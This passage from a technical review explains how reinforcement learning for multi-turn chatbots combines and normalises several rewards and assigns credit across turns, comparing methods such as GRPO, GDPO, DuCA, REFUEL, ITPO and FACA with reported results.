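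The opposite can also happen, and a small signal can take over. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language models to carry out tasks in simulated environments, including a text-based household. In the household, a completed task earned 10 points and a failed one 0. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, and it earned a small reward when its predictions improved. In a group where every attempt fails, the main reward is the same for all, so only the small one varies. Let s be the prediction score and λ its weight. If nothing else varies much, the advantage is

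$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar s}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the weight on the prediction reward. Wang tried weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three runs ended with success rates of 1% or less. The household models learned to predict their next observation almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Without the division, success returned to the level of models that had no prediction reward.

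The same could happen when training a chatbot. If every conversation in a group gets the same session rating, a reward for tone or length can determine the whole update, however small its weight.

### Normalising each signal separately

One response to the scale problem is to normalise before adding. Liu and colleagues call their version Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, or GDPO. It applies GRPO's formula to each signal k separately and adds the resulting advantages with their weights. For reply i,

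$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, A_{k,i}$$

GDPO then normalises the sums once more across the whole batch, so that adding more signals does not make the updates larger.

Liu and colleagues also want to preserve information that GRPO loses. Suppose two replies compete on two yes-or-no signals. In one group, the better reply satisfies one signal and the other reply satisfies none. In another, the better reply satisfies both. GRPO adds the signals first and gives advantages of +1 and −1 in both groups. GDPO, before its batch step, gives ±1 in the first group and ±2 in the second, so the reply with both successes has a stronger effect. (The paper's own values are 0.71 and 1.41, because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

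Separate normalisation also keeps a signal's weight from cancelling out when the main reward is the same for every reply, because developers apply the weight after the division. A tone signal with a weight of 0.01 then contributes only a hundredth of its normalised value. Separate normalisation is especially useful for constraints. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that when developers add the signals before normalising, changing one multiplier also shifts the balance among the other signals. In the paper's tests on a grid game, a driving benchmark and mathematics problems, separate normalisation kept the models closer to the limits.

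GDPO did better than GRPO in most of Liu's comparisons. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. It reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. On AIME, a DeepSeek-R1 model of the same size scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. It had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO left its accuracy almost unchanged while cutting the share of overlong replies from 91.5% to 6.5%.

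Liu and colleagues also tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This change had fixed Wang's models, but the tool-calling model trained with it produced no correctly formatted answers.

Other teams have found smaller gains or serious failures. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics with rewards for accuracy and length:

| Method | Accuracy, 4B model | Accuracy, 8B model |
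|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.78% | 33.31% |
| Add first, then normalise | 38.99% | 46.26% |
| Normalise separately, then add | 38.75% | 45.42% |
| GDPO | 13.41% | 14.69% |
| DVAO | 42.19% | 47.49% |

GDPO left both models far worse than before training, although nearly all their replies met the length limit. Normalising each score separately without GDPO's batch step did about as well as the plain sum, so the batch step or its implementation probably caused the decline. On tool use, however, GDPO was slightly more accurate than the plain sum for both models tested, and leaving out the batch step pushed the larger model below its starting accuracy.

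Jiang and colleagues' own method, DVAO, did best without giving the signals equal influence. It multiplies each normalised signal by its standard deviation, which restores the original scale:

$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, \sigma_k\, A_{k,i}}{\sum_k w_k\, \sigma_k} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,(r_{k,i} - \bar r_k)}{\sum_k w_k\, \sigma_k}$$

Within a group, the proportions match those of the plain weighted sum. Only the denominator differs, which makes the update smaller when the signals disagree. CorrGRPO, the method from Hu's team, also keeps the proportions and changes only the denominator. It had the highest average in their programming tests at all four model sizes. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 percentage points of each other on the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points ahead on the largest. Some of the gains from separate normalisation may therefore come from the size of the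 updates rather than from a fairer balance. However, the tests did not include signals whose scales differ tenfold, where balance should matter most.

Dividing each signal by its standard deviation is also a way of weighting it. A signal with weight w and standard deviation σ gets an effective weight of w/σ, which changes from group to group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO therefore still weights the signals implicitly and does not resolve conflicts between goals. If warmer replies are usually less accurate, putting both signals on the same scale does not remove the conflict.

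*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives evidence from training logs for using gates rather than separate normalisation. None of four GDPO variants beat a single score that counted the minor rewards only for correct answers. One variant ran out of memory and another was unstable, so implementation problems may partly explain the result. According to the logs, the first variant failed because it diluted correctness, making it one of five signals of equal standing.

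### DuCA: turns and sessions on separate scales

*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* describes Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment (DuCA), a method that normalises two of the levels of feedback separately. A team that includes researchers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery and services company, published it in March 2026.

The turn reward uses a gate. A reply normally earns up to 1 point, depending on how close it is to 30 tokens long, but a reply that breaks the rules gets −2. As the paper writes the condition, the penalty applies only if a reply is both repetitive and nearly identical to a standard sales script. The session reward is

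$$R_{\text{session}} = \alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{conversion}] - \beta \cdot S_{\text{violation}}$$

The indicator is 1 if the customer is ready to buy and 0 otherwise. S_violation adds up breaches such as false promises, and α and β are weights.

Two separate outputs of a network predict the return at each turn, one for turn rewards and one for the session reward. These predictions are the comparison levels for the advantages. For the session reward, which arrives only at the end and which DuCA does not discount, the advantage is

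$$A_{\text{session}}^{(t)} = R_{\text{session}} - V_{\text{session}}(s_t)$$

where V is the prediction and s_t the conversation up to turn t. DuCA then normalises each kind of advantage across a batch and adds the two:

$$\hat A_{\text{turn}} = \frac{A_{\text{turn}} - \mu_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{session}} = \frac{A_{\text{session}} - \mu_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}} + \epsilon}$$

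$$A_{\text{total}} = w_{\text{turn}}\, \hat A_{\text{turn}} + w_{\text{session}}\, \hat A_{\text{session}}$$

Here μ and σ are the batch mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both weights are 1 in the main experiments.

The order in which the signals are added and normalised can determine whether training makes a reply more or less likely. Suppose a reply is 0.1 above average on the turn signal, which has a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.5 below average on the session signal, which has a standard deviation of 1.0. Adding the signals before normalising gives −0.4/1.005, or about −0.4, so training discourages the reply. Normalising each signal before adding gives 1 − 0.5 = +0.5, so training encourages it.

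A user simulator played the customers in the experiment. The researchers trained it on 10,000 samples from online sales conversations and gave it personas such as a price-sensitive or skeptical buyer. Another language model judged whether each customer intended to buy.

| Method | Conversion | Compliance score | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.23% | 59.11 | 35.87% |
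| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 | 15.29% |
| GDPO | 22.51% | 68.53 | 17.22% |
| DuCA | 24.44% | 66.72 | 2.71% |
| DuCA without separate normalisation | 24.13% | 64.09 | 1.68% |
| DuCA trained on single turns | 21.64% | 60.09 | 41.75% |

DuCA's conversion rate is 1.56 percentage points above GRPO's. Without normalising its signals separately, DuCA still reaches 24.13%, so that step accounts for only 0.31 points. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take roughly 150,000 test conversations per version. Removing training on whole conversations has a much larger effect, lowering conversion by 2.8 points. GDPO, which also normalises signals separately, converts fewer customers than GRPO.

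The repetition figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation. The turn reward penalizes repetition, so if the session reward outweighed it, a model trained without separate normalisation should repeat itself more, but it repeated itself less. Separate normalisation was, however, associated with a higher compliance score, and simulated customers were less likely to notice they were talking to a machine (6.1% against 7.4% without it).

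The paper gives conflicting accounts of which signal dominates. According to the method section, session rewards vary far more and overwhelm the turn rewards. In the discussion of the training curves, GRPO and another baseline are unstable because turn rewards dominate the updates, and in the analysis of the version without separate normalisation, stable turn rewards dilute the session signal. Either signal could dominate in principle. Turn rewards range from −2 to 1 and the conversion indicator from 0 to 1, so the balance depends on α, β and how often each event occurs. Developers can settle the question for their own system by measuring the standard deviation of each signal before combining them.

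The researchers also report a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real conversion rates across 50 combinations of product and persona. This suggests that the simulator can distinguish easy sales from hard ones, but it is weaker evidence that real customers would respond to a newly trained chatbot as the simulated ones did.

### The cost for rare signals

Separate normalisation has a side effect on signals that almost never occur. For a signal that is 1 for a share p of replies and 0 for the rest, *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the normalised values

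$$A^{+} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

If one reply in 1,000 gets a thumbs-up, p is 0.001. Normalising over those 1,000 replies turns the thumbs-up into √999, or about 31.6, and gives each of the other replies about −0.03. A next-message signal that is positive for half the replies and negative for the other half becomes +1 and −1. With the earlier weights of 0.5 and 0.3, a single thumbs-up would contribute 15.8 to the advantage and a positive next message 0.3, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 in the plain weighted sum.

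The two normalised signals have equal variance over the whole batch, but 99.9% of the thumb signal's variance comes from one reply. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that updates based on rare successes are noisy because a single success can't be averaged with others. If the user clicked by accident or because the reply was flattering, the update still strongly reinforces that reply's peculiarities.

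Normalising within small groups limits the spike. In a group of 16 replies, the only reply with a thumbs-up gets a normalised score of √15, or about 3.9. But at one thumbs-up per 1,000 replies, about 98% of such groups would contain none. A reward model that predicts the chance of a thumbs-up can score the replies in those groups, but its predictions might differ by very little, say 0.0010 for one reply and 0.0012 for another. Normalisation enlarges that difference to the same scale as a large one, along with any error in the predictions.

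## How can a session's score be divided among its replies?

The simplest rule, called broadcasting, copies the session's rating to every reply. If the session ratings in the group have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the spreadsheet session's rating of 0.75 becomes an advantage of +1 for all four replies, including the one with the wrong formula.

Broadcasting can still work over many sessions. The policy chooses its replies partly at random, so after the same opening it sometimes writes the working formula and sometimes the wrong one. Sessions with the working formula get higher ratings on average, and the noise from the other replies averages out. But this can take a lot of data. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the working formula raises them by 0.1, it takes about 50 sessions with each formula for that difference to reach two standard errors. If the formula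 raises the rating by only 0.02, as one reply among many might, it takes about 1,250 sessions with each. Zhang estimates that in a 100-turn task with a yes-or-no outcome, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

According to Li's *AgentOPSD* (2026), broadcasting is still the usual practice. Li's method for agents that carry out tasks keeps the broadcast advantage but multiplies it by a different factor at each turn. The factor never changes the advantage's sign, so a mistake in a successful session still receives positive credit, but less of it.

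### Discounting and predicted scores

Discounting gives more credit to replies near the end. If a session of T replies ends with score R, reply t receives

$$\gamma^{T-t} R$$

Discounting suits results that depend mostly on what happened just before them. In a conversation, though, an early question may decide the outcome, while the last reply may be only a courtesy. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the sign-off gets the full 0.75 and the clarifying question gets 0.55. In a session of 20 replies, the first would get only 14% of the score. Discounting also gives the opening reply more credit for the same rating when the session is shorter, which can discourage clarifying questions.

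A value model uses the content of the conversation instead of the position of the reply. It is a network that predicts the final score from the conversation so far, and a reply's credit is the change in that prediction:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

For the last reply, the actual score takes the place of the next prediction. Suppose the value model makes the following predictions in the spreadsheet session:

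| Reply | Broadcast | Discounted | Prediction before the reply | Change in prediction | Final score minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clarifying question | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| 2. Wrong formula | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 | −0.25 | +0.15 |
| 3. Working formula | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.35 | +0.45 | +0.40 |
| 4. Friendly sign-off | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Generalized Advantage Estimation, the usual formula in Proximal Policy Optimization, covers everything between the last two columns. Without discounting, it is

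$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

With λ = 0, a reply's credit is only the change in prediction that follows it. With λ = 1, its credit is the final score minus the prediction, which is how DuCA treats its session reward. The reply with the wrong formula gets +0.15 when λ = 1, because the session ended better than the model had predicted. Lowering λ makes the mistake show up in the reply's credit, but also makes that credit depend more on the predictions.

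Those predictions are hard to learn. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that when a value model learns each prediction from the next one, the number of updates it needs to correct its bias can grow exponentially with the delay before the reward. Learning from final scores avoids this bias, but those scores vary with everything that happens later in the session. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, warns that prediction errors can also accumulate over long conversations.

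### Fitting shares to the total

*RUDDER* introduced return decomposition, in which a model learns from finished episodes how much each step contributed to the final score. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving reward from one step to another leaves the best policy unchanged if every episode keeps the same total. The ideal division gives each step the change in the expected final score:

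$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = Q(s_t, y_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

Here Q(s, y) is the expected final score after reply y to conversation s. With this division, each reply can be judged from its share alone, and learning is much faster.

The proof assumes that the policy is still trained to maximize the sum of the shares. Suppose a poor division gives the whole 0.75 to the sign-off. If developers train each reply on its return, all four replies still get 0.75, as with broadcasting. But if they train each reply only on its own share, the other three get 0, and the model learns only about the sign-off from that session.

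A common way to find the shares is to minimize the squared difference between their sum and the session's score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\left(R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_\theta(s_t, y_t)\right)^2\right]$$

τ is a session, R(τ) its score and r_θ the model that assigns the shares. In the spreadsheet session, giving each reply 0.1875 makes the loss zero. So do shares of 0.15, −0.35, 0.90 and 0.05, and so does giving everything to the sign-off. Other sessions narrow the choice, because the same model has to fit them all. But if sign-offs appear only after working formulas, and always do, the sessions determine only the sum of the two shares.

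Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the problem ill-posed, because there are far fewer scores than steps. Their method estimates the total from K randomly chosen steps and scales the result up, which saves computation in long episodes. They show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the loss:

$$T^2 \cdot \text{Var}(r_\theta) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\left(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\right)$$

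The variance measures how much the shares differ within an episode. With K = 2, the uneven division of the spreadsheet session carries a penalty of 1.09, more than the loss from missing the rating by a full point on the 0–1 scale. Equal shares carry no penalty, so the method chooses them over the uneven division without any new information about which reply helped.

Shares can also be learned by comparing sessions. Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, trained a model that adds or subtracts some satisfaction at each turn. Training rewarded the model when its total for a satisfied customer's session exceeded its total for a dissatisfied customer's. The data contained 1,294 sessions, each with one label. On complete test sessions, the model ranked a satisfied session above a dissatisfied one 86% of the time. On partial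 conversations, it beat models trained on copies of the session label, especially when many turns remained. The running total can therefore predict how a session will end, but the researchers did not check whether the model subtracted satisfaction at the right turns.

*Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) gives one way to use separate reply rewards in GRPO. It averages the reply rewards in each conversation, takes the mean and standard deviation of those averages across the group, and normalises every reply reward using that mean and standard deviation. The reply advantages in a conversation then average to the ordinary advantage of the whole conversation. If the reply rewards in a conversation are equal, each reply gets that same advantage, as in broadcasting.

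### GELI: shares guided by listeners' faces

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Global Reward to Local Rewards*, used facial expressions to choose among the possible divisions of a session's score. They used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 video conversations between people, with an average length of 31 minutes. After each conversation, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt.

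The method, GELI, trains a small text-only reward model on two losses at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{face}}$$

The first loss is the randomized one from Ren's team. The second pulls an utterance's share toward 1 if the listener's expression was positive and toward 0 otherwise. The researchers then trained Llama-2, an open model from Meta, to write utterances that the reward model scored highly. They trained on each utterance's own share, so a poor division could harm the result despite the proof in *RUDDER*.

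Crowdworkers read conversation excerpts and marked which models' replies met each criterion:

| Source of the reply | Emotional connection | Positivity | Would use again | Sensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the recording | 16.0% | 16.3% | 17.3% | 85.3% |
| Llama-2 before this training | 30.7% | 26.7% | 28.0% | 80.3% |
| Trained on the divided score only | 21.3% | 16.3% | 11.3% | 69.0% |
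| Trained on faces only | 22.7% | 25.3% | 26.0% | 90.0% |
| GELI | 39.7% | 44.3% | 41.7% | 80.7% |

Training on the divided score alone made Llama-2 worse. The reward model that produced this score predicted the totals better than a constant guess, with a mean squared error of 172 instead of 245, but it gave nearly the same share to every utterance. Utterances that met with a positive expression received only 0.007 more than the others. With GELI, the gap was 0.063, and the error on the totals rose only slightly, to 177.

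The ratings reflect how a short excerpt reads more than how a long conversation feels. The people in the recordings scored lowest for emotional connection, perhaps because transcribed speech is full of "uh huh" and "yeah". The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Asking a language model to divide the score

*Global Reward to Local Rewards* needs a camera and a hand-written rule for interpreting faces. Its successor, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025), instead uses o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, to divide the score. The prompt contains the transcript, the session score and an instruction to assign positive, negative or zero values to one speaker's utterances so that they add up to the score. A small reward model then learns to predict these values from the text, and Llama-2 trains on its output.

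A second version adds written descriptions of the listener's pitch, gaze and facial expression. In one conversation, one speaker asks the other whether they have finished college. The text-only version gave the question a neutral or slightly positive value, while the second version gave it a clearly negative one.

New crowdworkers rated replies to CANDOR excerpts:

| Training | Emotional connection | Positivity | Would use again | Sensible |
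|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 before this training | 20.7% | 22.0% | 16.3% | 94.3% |
| Divided score only | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 69.0% |
| GELI | 27.0% | 25.7% | 23.3% | 87.0% |
| o3-mini, text only | 23.7% | 25.3% | 20.0% | 93.7% |
| o3-mini, text and reactions | 25.0% | 23.3% | 21.3% | 94.7% |

GELI still led on connection, positivity and reuse, but its leads over the o3-mini versions were small compared with the spread between rounds of rating. The o3-mini versions kept more of the good sense in Llama-2's replies.

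The text-only version matters most for ordinary chatbots, which cannot see their users, but its results were mixed. On excerpts from SODA, a collection of machine-written social conversations, raters wanted to use it again in 3.7% of cases, compared with 5.3% for untrained Llama-2. On emotional-support conversations, they wanted to use it again in 31.1% of cases, compared with 17.1% for untrained Llama-2. GELI also scored 31.1% on these conversations, and the version with reactions scored 39.9%.

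The values from o3-mini's approach added up to the session scores much more closely, with a squared error of about 25. But utterances that met with a positive expression received no more credit than the others in the text-only version, and only 0.012 more in the version with reactions. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the credit went to the right utterances. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* also warns that small changes to the prompt can considerably change how the score is divided.

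### Comparing two endings of one conversation

Developers can avoid dividing the score by changing one reply and watching how the session ends. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, do this in a method called REFUEL:

1. The current policy talks to a user simulator up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. The policy writes two alternative replies, y and y′, to the same conversation s.
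3. The policy and the simulator continue both conversations to the end.
4. A reward model scores each complete conversation, and the difference between the scores, R − R′, becomes the training target.

The difference is an unbiased estimate of how much better one reply is than the other:

$$\mathbb{E}[R - R'] = Q(s, y) - Q(s, y')$$

Each final score is a random draw whose average is by definition the Q of the reply that began that branch. Luck in later turns can raise or lower a single score, but its average effect is zero. Both branches share the same earlier turns, so those turns give neither reply an advantage.

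REFUEL then adjusts the policy so that the change in the replies' relative probability matches the difference in scores:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid s)} - \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid s)}\right) \approx R - R'$$

η sets the size of the step. Suppose the spreadsheet session branches at reply 2. One branch gives the working formula immediately and ends with a rating of 1.0. The other gives the wrong formula and ends with 0.75. With η = 1, the target is to multiply the odds of the working formula over the wrong one by e^0.25, or about 1.28. A single pair can still mislead, since only the average over many pairs is unbiased.

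The estimate is also only as good as the simulator, because real users can't forget a reply and try the alternative. Zhang shows that logs of past conversations cannot always replace simulated restarts. Suppose a chatbot uses a stored profile to give experts short answers and beginners long ones, and everyone is satisfied. If the log omits the profile, the log can't show whether swapping the answers would help or hurt. *MICA* points out that restarting at every turn would make the number of branches grow exponentially. REFUEL avoids this by branching once per conversation.

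In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-70B played the user and Gao's team trained the smaller Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 compared the resulting conversations with those of the original 8B model on 500 test prompts. The baselines in the table use REBEL, an earlier method with the same kind of update.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.4% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 53.0% | 55.4% |
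| REBEL, last reply only, fresh conversations | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| REBEL, any turn, openings from a dataset | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| REFUEL | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

REFUEL has the highest average win rate of the trained models, 56.6% compared with 54.2% for both baselines, and its advantage appears from the third turn. Gao and colleagues emphasize that it overtakes the 70B model in long conversations, but its leads of 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 points at turn 5 could be due to chance, because each win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points.

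### Choosing between whole conversations

REFUEL needs a numerical score for each conversation, but the method in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) needs only a choice between two conversations. The paper argues that judging replies one at a time is misleading because a reply's quality depends on what follows. When a chatbot lacks information, for example, a rater can't tell whether asking a question is better than answering directly until the user has responded and the chatbot has used the response.

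In Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), the policy generates two conversations from the same starting prompt. A preference model estimates the probability that one is better than the other, and this probability is the final reward. MTPO avoids scoring individual replies, but it still has to assign credit among them, using a value model that predicts the outcome at each turn.

Lang's team proves that a simplified form of the algorithm converges to a policy that no alternative beats in more than half of comparisons, apart from a penalty for drifting from the reference model. Such a policy makes sense even if preferences are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, a pattern that no single score per conversation can represent.

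In the main experiment, a small language model taught a topic to a simulated student who had a preferred way of learning, such as discussion rather than lectures. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and also judged the results. At 770 million parameters, the best version of MTPO won 72% of comparisons against a model trained on judgments of single replies and 71% against a model trained on numerical scores for whole conversations. The model trained on whole-conversation scores beat the one trained on single-reply judgments in only 55% of comparisons at this size, but in 82% at 3 billion parameters.

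Like REFUEL, one baseline continued the conversation from two alternative replies and compared the endings, but the researchers collected these comparisons before training. With a smaller model as judge, this baseline won only 48.5% of the time against training on direct judgments of the replies. Lang and colleagues suggest that such estimates become biased when the policy changes. REFUEL generates new pairs from the current policy at each iteration, which should reduce this bias.

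A second experiment tested how much information is lost by training on choices between conversations instead of numerical scores. A simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price. Training on the prices gave an average reward of 58.4, and training with MTPO on the choices alone gave 57.1. A formula based on the prices generated the choices, so they were more consistent than human preferences would be.

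### Learning the shares during training

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, return to dividing the score but learn the division while the policy trains. Their method, ITPO, uses a second language model that starts as a copy of the policy. It compares the probability this model gives to each token with the probability from a fixed reference model, and adds up the results over reply k:

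$$S_k = \beta \sum_{j} \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{k,j} \mid \cdot)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{k,j} \mid \cdot)}$$

Training adjusts the second model so that the sum of S over all replies predicts the session's outcome. Replies that tend to appear in successful sessions gain probability and therefore a higher S. The normalised version of ITPO then uses these values to divide the actual outcome R:

$$r_k = R \cdot \frac{e^{S_k/\eta}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\eta}}$$

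A very small η gives the whole score to one reply, and a very large η divides it equally. If the spreadsheet replies had S values of 1, −1, 2 and 0, then η = 1 would divide the 0.75 into about 0.18, 0.02, 0.48 and 0.07. No share can be negative, so the reply with the wrong formula gets a negative advantage only if its share is below the average for the second turn of other conversations in the group. In a session that scores 0, every share is 0, so the shares don't show which reply caused the failure.

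The tests of ITPO used three tasks with simulated users. A tutor had to draw out the details of a mathematics problem, a writing assistant had to reconstruct a document the user had in mind, and a medical assistant had to reach a diagnosis. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Correct answers in tutoring | Overlap with target document | Diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
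| Value model | 26.8 | 40.6 | 58.4 |
| Broadcasting | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random shares | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Shares from a language-model judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| ITPO | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| Normalised ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

All the trained versions except the value model used GRPO. Random shares did no better than broadcasting overall, so the gains from ITPO depend on which replies get the credit. The value model did well at writing but fell eight points behind broadcasting on diagnosis. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to outcomes being hard to predict when users' behavior varies so much. These tasks were scored on measures such as whether an answer was correct, which are more reliable than a user's rating, so real session ratings may be harder to divide.

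The team also asked three experts to identify the best and worst replies in 32 conversations. Normalised ITPO matched 48 of the 64 choices, while random picks would be expected to match about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58. The training experiment used a much smaller judge, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, because calling a commercial model throughout training would have been slow and expensive. A stronger judge might therefore divide scores better than the one in the table.

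## How can users' reactions during a conversation be added to the final result?

Methods that divide a session's score among its replies estimate each reply's share from a number that arrives at the end. Users usually react much earlier, as in the spreadsheet session, where the user objected right after the wrong formula. Developers can therefore keep the final result as the main reward and add a smaller reward at each turn based on the user's reaction.

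### FACA: labeling the user's next message

*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, published in August 2026, introduces Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA). The researchers trained customer-service agents, chatbots that can also look up and change records. A user simulator plays the customer. A conversation's final result is 1 if the records end up in the correct state and 0 otherwise.

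FACA calculates the advantage in four steps:

1. The agent holds eight parallel conversations about the same request. GRPO normalises the eight final results, and every reply in a conversation gets that conversation's advantage.
2. Each customer message gets a label of +1, 0 or −1, which counts as feedback on everything the agent did since the customer's previous message.
3. FACA normalises the labels across the parallel conversations at the same turn.
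4. It multiplies the normalised label by 0.5 and adds it to the advantage from the final result.

For turn q of conversation k, the advantage is

$$A_{k,q} = A_k^{\text{final}} + 0.5\,\frac{f_{k,q} - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

where f is the label, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the labels at that turn.

| What the customer does | Label |
|---|---|
| Agrees to a proposal, supplies a requested detail, or ends the conversation satisfied | +1 |
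| Answers vaguely, or the simulator's output is invalid | 0 |
| Asks what the agent meant, challenges a proposal, or changes their mind | −1 |

In the spreadsheet session, broadcasting gave the wrong formula an advantage of +1 because the session ended well. Suppose there were eight parallel sessions, and this user objected at that turn while the other seven reacted positively. The objection's normalised value is −√7, or about −2.65. Adding half of that to the advantage gives 1 − 1.32 = −0.32, so training makes the wrong formula less likely even though the session succeeded.

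The labels can also provide a training signal when the final results do not. In 39% of the groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one, all eight conversations succeeded or all eight failed, so the advantage from the final result was zero. However, matching conversations by turn number is only approximate, because at turn 5 one agent may still be checking the customer's identity while another is already changing the booking.

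The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, three times each, and compared them with models trained in the same way on the final result alone. Across nine sets of customer-service tasks, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.66% to 40.57% for the 8B model and from 42.51% to 52.73% for the 14B model. Most of the gain came from the two sets about telephone service:

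| Tasks | 8B, final result only | 8B, FACA | 14B, final result only | 14B, FACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom (two sets) | 30.3% | 47.4% | 38.5% | 83.2% |
| The other seven sets | 35.9% | 38.6% | 43.7% | 44.0% |

Outside Telecom, the larger model gained only 0.4 percentage points. The researchers suggest that reactions are more informative in Telecom because customers change settings on their own phones and report whether each step worked. An airline customer usually can't see whether the agent changed the right record. Training covered only airline and retail tasks, so the Telecom gains show that the learned behavior carried over to a new kind of task.

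Part of the gain may come from avoiding one kind of mistake. In one run of the 14B models, FACA solved 73 tasks in the first Telecom set that the comparison model did not. In 68 of them, the comparison model had reached the test's error limit. In the example the paper describes, it kept trying to operate the customer's phone itself.

To check whether the content and timing of the reactions mattered, the researchers changed the labels and retrained the 8B model once for each change:

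| Labels used in training | All nine sets | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| None (final result only) | 34.70% | 30.26% |
| Correct labels | 39.37% | 47.37% |
| Labels shifted by one turn | 33.92% | 29.39% |
| Random labels | 32.66% | 26.32% |
| Labels with reversed signs | 15.08% | 17.11% |

Shifting or randomising the labels removed the entire gain, so each reaction has to be matched to the reply it follows. Giving different replies different advantages is not enough on its own.

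These labels came from private notes in which the simulator recorded, before writing each customer message, what the customer was doing, such as confirming or challenging a proposal. The agent saw only the messages, but FACA used the notes. The simulator was also given the customer's full goal and instructions to confirm the right action and challenge a wrong proposal. A label could therefore contain information about whether the agent was correct. Real users do not supply such notes and often do not know whether a proposal is right. Developers would have to infer the labels from users' messages, and automatic detection misses much of the feedback in them.

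Even accurate labels can reward the wrong behavior. The paper points out that customers may challenge a correct refusal, and that giving +1 whenever a customer supplies a detail can reward unnecessary questions.

### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes an early experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away from it. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

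Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. Developers first choose a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. For a chatbot, a state is the conversation so far, and the potential might estimate how close the user is to a solution. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an additional

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

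This is called potential-based shaping. The theorem states that a policy is best with the added reward exactly when it is best without it. The reason is that the added rewards cancel out over a whole conversation. With T replies, their discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

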